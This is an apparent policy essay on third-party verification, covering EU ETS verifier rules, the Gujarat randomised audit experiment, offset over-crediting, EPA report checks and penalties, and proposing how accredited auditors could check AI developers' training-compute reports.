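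The verifier may test a sample if the risk analysis justifies it. Suppose the coal came in 1,000 deliveries of 100 tonnes and the clerk left out 35 of them. If the verifier picks 84 of the supplier's invoices at random and looks for each one in the spreadsheet, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing delivery. Picking entries from the spreadsheet and looking for the matching invoices would never reveal the omission, because the missing deliveries aren't in the spreadsheet. When a sample reveals an error, the verifier must ask what caused it and decide whether to test more.

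On the site visit, the verifier examines the meters, interviews staff, checks the installation's boundaries and looks for fuels missing from the report. At the coal plant, it learns that the ash samples supporting a 2% deduction for unburned carbon came from a single week, which is too little evidence for a whole year.

Verifiers can skip the site visit at some simple sites, such as those that burn only natural gas and measure it with officially controlled meters. Skipping it requires the authority's approval at all but the smallest sites. A verifier must always visit when it checks a site's emissions report for the first time, when the monitoring plan has changed significantly, or when it made no visit in the previous two years. It may visit a site by video if exceptional circumstances prevent a physical visit, but not otherwise, and it must then visit in person without undue delay.

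The operator must correct every misstatement the verifier reports, however small. A reviewer who took no part in the work and has a lead auditor's qualifications then examines the whole file. The verifier may not outsource this review.

The verifier reaches one of four conclusions: the report is satisfactory, it contains a material misstatement that the operator did not correct, there was too little evidence to judge it, or departures from the monitoring plan left too much unclear. If the plan itself breaks the monitoring rules, the verifier must report the breach, even though the authority approved the plan.

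### How large an error matters

EU law sets no percentage for reasonable assurance, but it sets the materiality level at 5% of reported emissions for installations in categories A and B and 2% for category C. These levels come from the text consolidated on 1 January 2025. The European Commission lists a further amendment, from June 2025, on "certain aspects" of verification and accreditation.

The coal plant is in category B, so its materiality level is 5% of 223,658 tonnes, or 11,183 tonnes.

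| Error | Tonnes missing | Share of reported emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 deliveries left out | 8,278 | 3.7% |
| Unjustified deduction for unburned carbon | 4,564 | 2.0% |
| Both | 12,842 | 5.7% |

Neither error reaches 5% alone, but the verifier has to add them together, and the total is material. Under the 2% level for category C, each would be material by itself.

Suppose the operator adds the missing deliveries but insists on its deduction. The report now gives 231,770 tonnes, which is 4,730 tonnes (2.0%) too low. The verifier could find the report satisfactory but would have to describe the remaining error, and the authority could then correct the total. At €80 an allowance, the deduction saves the operator about €378,000, so it has good reason to defend it.

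The verifier can also treat an error below the materiality level as material because of its nature or circumstances, for instance if the operator knew that its samples were inadequate. An error of any size is material if it could affect how the authority treats the report, and this rule is important for compute thresholds.

If a meter is as accurate as its tier requires, its remaining error doesn't count as a misstatement. A verified total can therefore differ from the true one because of permitted measurement error, as well as small mistakes that the verifier missed or the operator did not correct.

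### How verifiers get and keep their accreditation

The licensing system builds on international standards. ISO/IEC 17029 sets general requirements for firms that verify claims, ISO 14065 applies them to environmental information, and ISO/IEC 17011 covers the bodies that accredit verifiers. EU law presumes that verifiers meeting the relevant standards also meet the matching parts of the regulation. This presumption does not cover some central rules, including those on correcting errors, forming an opinion and skipping site visits.

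A firm can issue reports only for the activities in its scope of accreditation. One accredited for cement kilns can't verify an airline unless it is also accredited for aviation. When the EU created a second emissions trading system for suppliers of heating and road fuels, it added a scope for verifying their reports. The draft amendment that added this scope, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2024), explains that accreditation bodies needed specific criteria for judging verifiers.

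Every auditor must know the ETS rules, data auditing and the technical side of monitoring in the relevant sector. A team can also bring in technical experts on narrow subjects, who work under the lead auditor's direction and must have a sufficient understanding of auditing. The firm must send a competent evaluator to watch its auditors on site.

Before the national accreditation body grants accreditation, its assessors examine the firm's files and watch the firm's staff carry out a verification, which is known as a witnessed audit. The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), guidance on an earlier version of the rules, describes yearly surveillance after accreditation and a reassessment before the certificate expires. If the accreditation body suspends a verifier, it must inform the authority. Experts from other countries' accreditation bodies take part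 in peer evaluations of the accreditation body itself.

The independence rules bar a verifier from checking a monitoring system it helped to design. They also exclude firms that share owners, managers or finances with the operator, and require verifiers to be independent of bodies that trade allowances. A lead auditor who has verified the same installation for five years in a row must then take a three-year break from it. But the firm can keep the client by appointing another lead auditor, and the operator still chooses and pays the firm.

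### Why a clean opinion is weak evidence

These rules describe careful work, but neither the rules nor the verifiers' opinions show how often verifiers miss errors. Operators correct errors before the verifier gives its opinion, so a verifier that finds every error and one that barely looks can both issue satisfactory opinions.

Reviews by national authorities are better evidence, but they are hard to compare across countries. According to the European Commission, some countries checked all emissions reports in 2012, while others checked only a share, chosen by risk. A country that picks the most suspicious reports will find more errors per report than one that checks them all, even if its verifiers are just as good.

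The changes to the rules indicate where regulators saw weaknesses. The European Commission's 2024 draft stated that experience had shown that verification reports need to explain when and why verifiers made virtual visits, and give the date of the last in-person visit. Authorities and accreditation bodies needed this information to monitor compliance. The draft justified rotating lead auditors in the new fuel system as a way to protect impartiality. Neither change came with an estimate of how many tonnes of emissions verifiers had missed.

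A direct measurement would require a second team to repeat a random sample of verifications without seeing the first team's results. Repeating them would cost almost as much as the original work on those sites, but a compute regime could include a cheaper version in its licensing from the start.

### AI auditors without licences

Leading AI developers are about to hire external auditors with no such licensing behind them. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the companies should establish:

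- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it.

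*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

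The Accord's deadline for hiring auditors is a month earlier than the deadline for the standards that the audited controls must meet. An ETS verifier, by contrast, works from a monitoring plan that the authority approved before the year began. The Accord's audits also cover safety controls, so an auditor could meet all of the agreement's requirements without checking compute use.

Executives of audit firms have criticised the lack of rules for their own trade. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if accreditation became the norm. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for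 rules, partly because they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both arguments serve commercial interests, but the gap is real. The ETS rules cover each of Desai's points and even specify which past consulting work disqualifies a verifier.

Illinois has gone further than the Accord. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, must have an independent audit every year from 2028. The audit covers compliance with the state's AI safety law and the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence". Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days.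 Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York require developers only to describe how they use third parties.

These are requirements for an auditor, but an accreditation system also needs a body that tests whether a firm meets them and can stop it from auditing if it doesn't. Bramwell (2026) writes in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes "a profession that does not exist".

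### A licence for compute auditors

Existing accreditation bodies could license compute auditors by adding new scopes, as they did for heating and road fuels. In the ETS, scopes follow industries. For compute they should follow the kind of evidence an auditor has to judge:

| Scope | What the auditor must be able to check |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on the developer's own clusters | Chip inventories, job logs, utilisation and recomputation |
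| Training on rented chips | Usage records and invoices from several cloud companies, without double counting |
| Later training and data generation | Discarded samples, private data and runs in which a model learns from its own answers |
| Merged and modified models | The history of the weights, including training by other companies |

An audit team would need a cluster engineer who can tell from job logs and power readings what the chips were doing. It would also need someone who has trained large models and would notice, for instance, if a developer claimed full recomputation when its code stored most of the activations. A data forensics specialist would look for deleted or backdated logs. The lead auditor should be a professional auditor who knows how to draw a sample and when to refuse an opinion. Few people have all these skills, but the ETS model allows a team to combine them.

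The auditors would also see code and perhaps weights that competitors or foreign governments would like to steal. Everyone with access should pass security vetting, and may need a government clearance if the cluster also does classified work. To limit the risk of theft, auditors could work at the developer's premises, on its machines, and take away only their notes and the final figures.

A site visit should take place while the main run is under way, since the developer may be using the cluster for something else a week after the run ends. In the data centre, the auditor would compare chips with the developer's inventory, starting from the racks to find any chips left off the list, just as the coal verifier starts from the invoices. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips in the building were missing from the inventory, checking 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them,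 but it wouldn't detect unlisted chips in another building.

Much of the evidence would be in the developer's offices, so the auditor would visit them, just as ETS verifiers also visit a company's headquarters when staff process data there. The auditor should watch an engineer extract the logs directly from the system, because a developer could edit a file before sending it. The auditor would then interview the people who started, stopped and restarted the run, and observe the short training rerun described earlier.

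For the materiality level, 5% of the reported total is a reasonable starting point, but a smaller error should also count as material if it could change how the law treats the model. Suppose a developer reports 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and has left out fine-tuning worth 4% of that. The corrected total is about 9.7 × 10^24, close enough to the EU threshold that, under the tiers suggested earlier, the law would treat the model as above it. The auditor should call this error material, just as an ETS verifier does with an error that could change how the authority treats a report.

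A percentage limit is too loose for very large runs. Five per cent of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is 10^25, enough to train a second model that would require notification. Unexplained chip time therefore needs a fixed limit as well, for example 10^24 FLOP. On the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier sections, at 40% utilisation, that is about 694,000 chip-hours, or 1.6% of the cluster's time over 90 days. A developer with complete job logs could probably account for the other 98.4%. The fixed limit should apply only to unexplained chip time, because the ordinary uncertainty in a large total can be well above 10^24 FLOP.

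The auditor's opinion should cover the named model and the clusters the auditor examined. It could give reasonable assurance about the compute total for that model on those clusters, but not assurance that the developer had trained nothing elsewhere. If the developer withheld logs, the auditor would have to state that it had too little evidence, and the authority could then make its own conservative estimate.

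The first applicants for a licence would have no real compute audits for assessors to witness. The accreditation body could run a modest training job on a public supercomputer, record the true compute total and then tamper with the records. It might delete two days of logs, relabel a fine-tuning job as a failed experiment and remove a rack from the inventory. Applicants would audit the altered records, and those that missed too many of the errors would not get a licence. Repeating the test every few years with new errors would also produce a detection rate for each firm, although real developers might hide compute more cleverly than the examiners do.

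### The shortage of independent experts

Most people who have run training on tens of thousands of chips did so at the companies an audit would cover, or at their suppliers. Many probably hold shares in a former employer or hope to work for a developer later. The ETS ban on staff with an actual or potential conflict of interest would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates, but relaxing it would defeat the purpose of an outside check.

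Few lead auditors would be needed. If each worked with one developer for five years and then spent three years away from auditing any developer, the six companies in the Accord would need about ten (6 × 8 ÷ 5 = 9.6). If both periods were three years, they would need twelve. But every audit would also need specialists and an independent reviewer, and the accreditation bodies would need experts to assess the auditors. Verifiers and accreditation bodies would be recruiting from the same few employers.

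Splitting the expertise across a team would help. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to judge controls and evidence, but that neither background is enough to assess every aspect of an AI system. A lead auditor from finance or emissions verification could direct engineers from universities and national supercomputing centres, who know large clusters but haven't worked for a developer. Former employees of developers could join as technical experts if they had sold their shares, waited perhaps two years and stayed away from their old employer's audits.

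Supercomputing engineers may not know the latest training methods, though, and a two-year wait makes a former employee's knowledge less current. Governments could employ a small group of specialists on long contracts and lend them to audit firms for the hardest questions. Firms would then not need to find a fully independent expert for every team, but governments would have to offer salaries that compete with what developers pay.

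## Who pays the verifier: offset markets and a field experiment

ETS rules require verifiers to pass competence checks and rotate their lead auditors, but the operator still chooses and pays the verifier. Suppose a verifier earns €40,000 a year from a plant and expects to keep the work for five years. It risks losing €200,000 in fees if it issues a strict opinion, but loses nothing by being lenient unless somebody finds out. Operators can also shop around, so a reputation for leniency brings in business.

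Cynthia Giles, a former EPA official, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor, argue that even honest auditors may, largely without noticing, interpret evidence in favour of the firm that pays them. REDD-Monitor reprinted their statements in *Caveat emptor*.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors. The scheme had safeguards much like those for ETS verifiers: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the required sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably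 not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants around two large cities that needed an audit from a private firm. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

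- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

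Late in the second year the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. They could then compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the results were:

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
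| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution under the new ones, so the result can't be due to better firms joining the new scheme.

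The plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also had a large influence on the average, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

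Because the researchers introduced the rules as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because without back-checks a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side, and without assignment auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The package also did not end false reporting, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

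Gujarat adopted only some of the experiment's reforms. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had not begun on-site back-checks four years later. India's 2025 national audit rules go less far, letting companies hire their own auditors and leaving fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

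### How an offset credit is made

An offset credit certifies that a project avoided or removed one tonne of emissions. For avoided emissions, the basic calculation is

Credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

The baseline is what would have happened without the project. Suppose a forest project's developer predicts that farmers and loggers would otherwise clear 1,000 hectares a year, and satellites show that they cleared 600. If each hectare holds carbon equal to 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns credits for 400 hectares, or 160,000 tonnes. But if they would have cleared only 650 hectares without the project, it saved 50 hectares, or 20,000 tonnes. Seven out of eight credits would then represent no reduction, even though the satellites measured the clearing perfectly.

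An auditor can check the 600 hectares and whether the developer followed the approved method when it predicted 1,000, but cannot inspect the forest as it would have been without the project. After the audit, a registry issues the credits. The largest registry in the voluntary market is Verra, a nonprofit that also writes the standards.

### What later studies found

Researchers estimate the missing baseline from places that had no project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined 27 forest projects in six countries. It compared each project site with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of similar areas whose past deforestation matched the site's. Later deforestation in those areas served as the estimate of what would have happened at the site without the project.

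After West and colleagues discarded poor matches, 26 sites remained, and only six showed evidence of reduced deforestation. For 18 projects with enough published data, the developers' forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers estimated in their preprint that 5.5 million of these, about 6%, represented additional reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from the same projects to offset their emissions.

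*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) disputes this assessment. The choice of control areas is open to argument, since no two forests face identical pressures, and the estimate for a single project could be well off. But later evaluations also found over-crediting. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. The science magazine Eos reports that actual forest preservation matched only 13.2% of the credits.

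*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2025), a preprint, combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects and also finds substantial over-crediting, though many of the projects did slow deforestation. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* puts the overselling at about tenfold. In it, the lead researcher, Tom Swinfield, explains that developers had often predicted a higher risk of deforestation than the forests faced.

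The problem extends beyond forests. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all those issued. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions:

| Project type | Share of credits that were real |
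|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying waste sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

The sample depends on which projects academics chose to study, so the average may not hold for the rest of the market.

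### The auditors' part and their reply

Auditors had approved these credits. Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, blame the market's structure. They found that 21 of Verra's 33 active auditors had taken part in the 305 audits of 95 Verra projects already known to have received far too many credits. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles describes counting more than 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit.

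Verra, the registry, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked the 95 out of 2,485 registered projects because they knew those projects' credits were overstated. The auditors' trade association argues that its members check whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for the quality of credits. Giles and Coglianese reply that they never presented the sample as typical and wanted only to see whether a few bad auditors were to blame.

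Their count rules out a few bad auditors as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that payment was the cause. In so small a market, 305 audits would probably have involved most of the firms even if every auditor had been scrupulous and only the registry's methods were at fault. The association's defence also creates a problem for the registries, because buyers have heard for years that auditors guarantee the credits.

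Verra's main reform is new methods for setting baselines. West and colleagues recommend "dynamic" baselines, which follow current deforestation in comparison areas instead of staying fixed for ten years, or baselines that governments set for whole regions. Verra also says it holds auditors accountable. But developers still choose and pay their auditors, and Giles and Coglianese point out that Verra's own fees rise with the number of credits.

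### Germany's projects in China

Some credits failed for reasons unrelated to a baseline. Germany let oil companies meet part of their climate targets for transport fuels by funding emission cuts at oil and gas fields abroad. Jain, Jenarthan and Prado (2026), in *Germany*, call this the country's only statutory scheme of its kind. Many of the projects were in China, and European firms audited them.

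In 2024 the public broadcaster ZDF reported on suspected fake climate projects, and the German parliament's environment committee took up the matter in June. By then the Federal Environment Agency (UBA), which had approved the projects, was under pressure to investigate. Clean Energy Wire's *Investigating fraudulent climate projects* reports that the UBA was examining 40 projects and wanted a joint site visit, which required China's consent. The UBA also hired a law firm with a partner in China. According to a Bundestag document, the firm found grounds for suspicion at 45 of 66 projects.

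In September 2024 UBA announced that it had blocked credits for eight projects. The organisers of seven withdrew their applications, which covered 159,574 tonnes, after UBA confronted them with inconsistencies and threatened an on-site inspection. The eighth project had started too early to qualify. Insurance Journal (2024) put the value of the rejected credits at €18 million. UBA also reported that Berlin prosecutors had opened an investigation into 17 managers and employees of the verification firms, on suspicion of deceiving the agency about whether some projects existed or at least qualified. The government stopped registering new projects.

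An honest visit could have shown whether a project existed. The verifiers either failed to find this out or, if the prosecutors are right, lied about it. The prospect of an inspection by someone the organisers had not hired stopped the seven applications.

An independent verifier can still be deceived by its client. The American company C-Quest Capital earned credits by distributing cookstoves and surveying a sample to see how many were in use. In *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), prosecutors alleged that employees repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the sample, then reported them as working. An unannounced check of stoves outside the sample would have been harder to prepare for. After reviewing 22 of the company's projects, Verra cancelled 5,004,915 excess credits at the company's request.

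### How much each cause explains

In the Gujarat audits, a second team could measure the same chimney, so there was no baseline to dispute. The false reports came from how plants hired and paid auditors and from the lack of checks on the auditors' work.

For forest credits, the baseline explains more than who pays the auditor. A government-paid auditor would have checked the 1,000-hectare forecast against the same registry method and would often have had to accept it. West and colleagues call exaggerated baselines the biggest part of the problem. The figures from Probst and colleagues also suggest that payment isn't the main cause, because developers usually pay the auditors across these markets, yet the share of real credits ranged from 68% to no detectable reduction. Easy measurement doesn't guarantee good credits either, since only 16% of the credits for destroying SF₆ were real.

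The two causes also reinforce each other. Registry methods let developers choose favourable data, and an auditor who wants to keep the client has little reason to challenge the choice. Nobody has randomly varied who pays offset auditors, so we can't tell how many of the excess credits each cause produced. Probably, unobservable baselines account for most of the excess in forestry and wind power, and weak checking of facts accounts for the suspected fakes in China.

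### Paying compute auditors

Auditing a finished training run doesn't require a baseline, because the auditor has to establish how many operations the developer actually carried out. Some exclusions call for judgement, such as whether a job was a failed experiment, but the evidence is in records of what happened. Compute audits therefore avoid the main weakness of offsets, but they still have the conflict of interest.

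Gujarat's pollution limits are also closer to a compute threshold than the ETS is, because it mattered most whether a reading was above or below the limit. Auditors there reported readings just under the limit, and a compute auditor who wanted to please a developer could just as easily accept a figure of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a 10^25 threshold. The researchers could see that readings clustered below the limit because they had hundreds of them. If only ten models a year came near the threshold, a regulator could hardly tell such a cluster from chance.

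Losing a client also hurts an audit firm more in a small market. If three firms each audited two of the six developers in the White House Accord, a firm that lost one client would lose half its compute-audit income. The authority could remove that threat by assigning auditors at random, but this requires enough eligible firms. If one of the three had advised the developer and another had just finished its term there, only one would be eligible. Accrediting more firms or adding a public audit team would help. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's systems, and three years might suit a large developer.

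A levy on developers could fund the audits, much as provincial governments in China pay verifiers from public money. The levy should not depend on reported compute, because that would reward underreporting. Equal shares or a percentage of revenue would be safer. Six contributors could also easily influence the pool together, so the law should fix the levy in advance and let the authority, not the developer, approve extra hours. The fee has to cover the real cost of the work, as the Gujarat prices show.

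Back-checks need a different design when there are few audits. Rechecking 20% of six audits a year means about one audit, so a firm could go years without a recheck. It would be better to recheck part of every audit. For a 90-day run, a second team could examine 18 days chosen at random. If the auditor had accepted false logs for ten of the 90 days, the team would have about a 91% chance of picking at least one of them. The developer would have to deposit copies of its logs where it can't alter them. Engineers from national supercomputing centres could do the rechecking, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Alberta's government already has a sample of emissions reports verified a second time.

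Liability works only if someone is likely to discover the error. As with forged measurements, the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure has to exceed the gain. Suppose a client is worth €3 million to an auditor over three years. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty has to exceed €60 million, which could bankrupt a small audit firm and would deter the few qualified firms from taking the work. If back-checks raise the chance to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed €6 million. Liability should cover false statements and careless work but not honest estimates within the permitted uncertainty, or auditors would refuse to give opinions on any training run close to the threshold.

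Back-checks are the easiest remedy to add to the Accord's voluntary audits, because the companies could keep hiring their own auditors. But with back-checks alone, an auditor who hopes to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient. If the companies won't give up the choice of auditor, they could at least commit to one firm for three years at a fixed fee, with no right to dismiss it over its findings.

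## Checks and penalties by the public authority

A public authority can check companies' reports with its own staff and software instead of relying on verifiers whom the companies pay. The EPA does this in the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covers more than 8,000 industrial sites and fuel suppliers. In Quebec and Alberta, private verifiers examine the reports first, and the government then checks some or all of them again. The EU's AI Office is closer to the EPA's position because no private auditor has to examine the compute figures it receives, but it has far fewer reports to compare.

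### Electronic checks in the United States

American companies certify that their own reports are true, accurate and complete. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Report Verification* (2017) explains what happens before and after that. While an employee enters the data, the software points out missing fields and unlikely values. The company can usually submit the report anyway, but a few critical errors, such as an empty required field, block it. The EPA then runs further checks:

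- Range checks look for impossible or unlikely values, such as more than 8,784 operating hours in a year (the number of hours in a leap year).
- Statistical checks compare a site with similar sites.
- Algorithm checks test whether related figures agree, for example whether the quarters add up to the annual total.
- Outside data checks compare the report with other records, such as those the company gave the Department of Energy.
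- Year-to-year checks look for unusual changes since the last report.

EPA staff review the flagged figures by hand and contact the company if they suspect an error. The company must either explain why the figure is right or correct it and resubmit the report.

*Evaluation of Alternative Verification Approaches For Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule Subparts* (Grogan-McCulloch, 2013), a memorandum for the EPA, gives results for the first two years. The agency used about 1,400 checks on the 2010 reports and queried roughly 2,360 of 6,700 sites (35%). The next year, it used about 3,700 checks and queried 3,440 of 8,000 sites (43%). The increase doesn't necessarily mean reporting got worse, since the EPA had added checks and new industries had joined. Companies resubmitted many corrected reports, but the memorandum doesn't give the number, so we can't tell how many queries revealed real errors.

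The EPA considered private verifiers but rejected them in 2009. They would have cost companies thousands of dollars per site, and the agency would have had to set up accreditation and screen each verifier for conflicts of interest. The agency would still have run its own checks, because comparing all the reports can reveal errors that a verifier at one site would miss. Combining private verification with the agency's checks would have delayed publication until eight to ten months after the reporting deadline. Inspections alone would not have been enough, since even 100 visits a year would have covered only 1.25% of sites.

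The programme requires companies to report their emissions but not to buy allowances for them, so they have less reason to cheat than operators in the ETS. Electronic checks are good at catching honest mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, but a company with money at stake could choose false figures that pass them. The programme also gives companies more freedom than an EU monitoring plan does. According to EPA's *GHGRP Methodology and Verification*, they can generally choose among several calculation methods and change method even within a year, which makes a sudden drop in emissions harder to interpret.

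Some companies objected to handing over data that competitors could use, such as production quantities. Grogan-McCulloch describes a tool that checks such data without the EPA keeping them. The company enters the figures, and the software calculates the emissions, tests the inputs and deletes them when the session ends. The EPA receives the result and a list of possible errors, and can see whether the company replaced the calculated total with its own figure. The company keeps a file of the inputs for inspectors.

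The AI Office could use a similar tool for parameter counts, training tokens and chip numbers, which developers also want to keep secret. The tool could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each developer's file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the file. An inspector would still have to compare the file with the original logs, because the fingerprint would match even if the developer had entered false figures from the start.

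The future of the American programme is uncertain. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of its 47 source categories. The exception is the petroleum sector, for which Congress made reporting mandatory in 2022, but a later law suspended this reporting until 2034 (E&E News, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October 2026. *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* (Jones, 2026) reported that the agency had not finalised the wider proposal as of 13 October.

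Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* notes that some companies asked the EPA to keep all or part of the programme, because the reports help them comply with foreign laws and show that their emissions are low. If the EPA stops collecting reports, its checks will end too, and only states with their own reporting rules will be able to run similar checks.

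### Government rechecks in Quebec and Alberta

Quebec's carbon market has only about 130 emitters, so the government can recheck every company's report. Companies report by 1 June each year, after an accredited private verifier has examined the report, and government staff do their own review in June and July. Officials told Dünnenberger and colleagues that this review was the biggest operational burden in the system. It requires engineers who know the province's industries well.

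The private verifiers check only emissions that count under the carbon market. Companies must also report other emissions, such as carbon dioxide from biomass, and the government regularly finds mistakes there. Its staff also find figures in the wrong units, and they find that some gas distributors use the American and federal Canadian reference temperature instead of Quebec's. Gas expands as it warms, so the same amount has about 1.7% more volume at 20°C than at 15°C. A distributor that made this mistake every year could pass a year-to-year check, but an engineer who knew the local rule would notice it.

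Compute reports are similarly vulnerable because the total leaves out work such as failed experiments. An auditor who examined only the included operations would miss a fine-tuning job that the developer had wrongly labelled a failed experiment. Either the auditor or the AI Office must therefore check the exclusions.

Alberta requires verification for sites that emit at least 100,000 tonnes a year and for smaller ones that opt in. Each year it selects a small sample of reports based on risk and pays other verifiers to re-examine them, which has helped correct errors that the first verifiers missed. The province still struggles to get consistent work from verifiers, although it made accreditation mandatory about five years ago. It now examines their working papers more closely and gives them more feedback.

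An Alberta official told Dünnenberger and colleagues that reviews find errors both for and against the reporting company. This suggests that many are honest mistakes, since deliberate errors should nearly always favour the company. But the official didn't say how many of each kind there were, and reviews are less likely to catch a skilful forgery.

The available figures don't allow a direct comparison of these systems' error rates. The EPA's figures count queries about unverified reports, while Dünnenberger and colleagues give no error rates for either province. Quebec's staff already recheck every report after a private verifier has seen it. The province could usefully publish how many tonnes they correct in the parts the verifier approved and, separately, in the parts outside the verifier's remit.

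### Penalties for missing allowances and false reports

In the EU ETS, an operator that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013. It must still surrender the missing allowances, and the authority publishes its name. An operator 1,000 allowances short would owe €100,000 before the inflation adjustment, plus about €80,000 to buy the missing allowances at €80 each. The penalty is effective because the registry shows every shortfall against the verified total.

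False reporting is harder to punish, because an operator that under-reports its emissions and surrenders allowances for the reported amount appears to have complied. In *Nordzucker* (Case C-148/14, 2015), the EU Court of Justice held that the €100 penalty doesn't apply if an operator surrendered allowances for its verified emissions and the authority later finds that the verified figure was too low. Member states must instead set their own penalties for misreporting, which EU law requires to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

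Such a penalty has to be higher than €100 a tonne unless the authority catches most false reports. The reasoning is the same as for forged measurements, except that an operator that is caught must also buy the allowance it avoided. Hiding a tonne therefore pays if

P > q × (P + F)

where P is the allowance price, q the chance of discovery and F the penalty per tonne. At a price of €80, a €100 penalty deters cheating only if the chance of discovery is above 44%. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed €720 a tonne.

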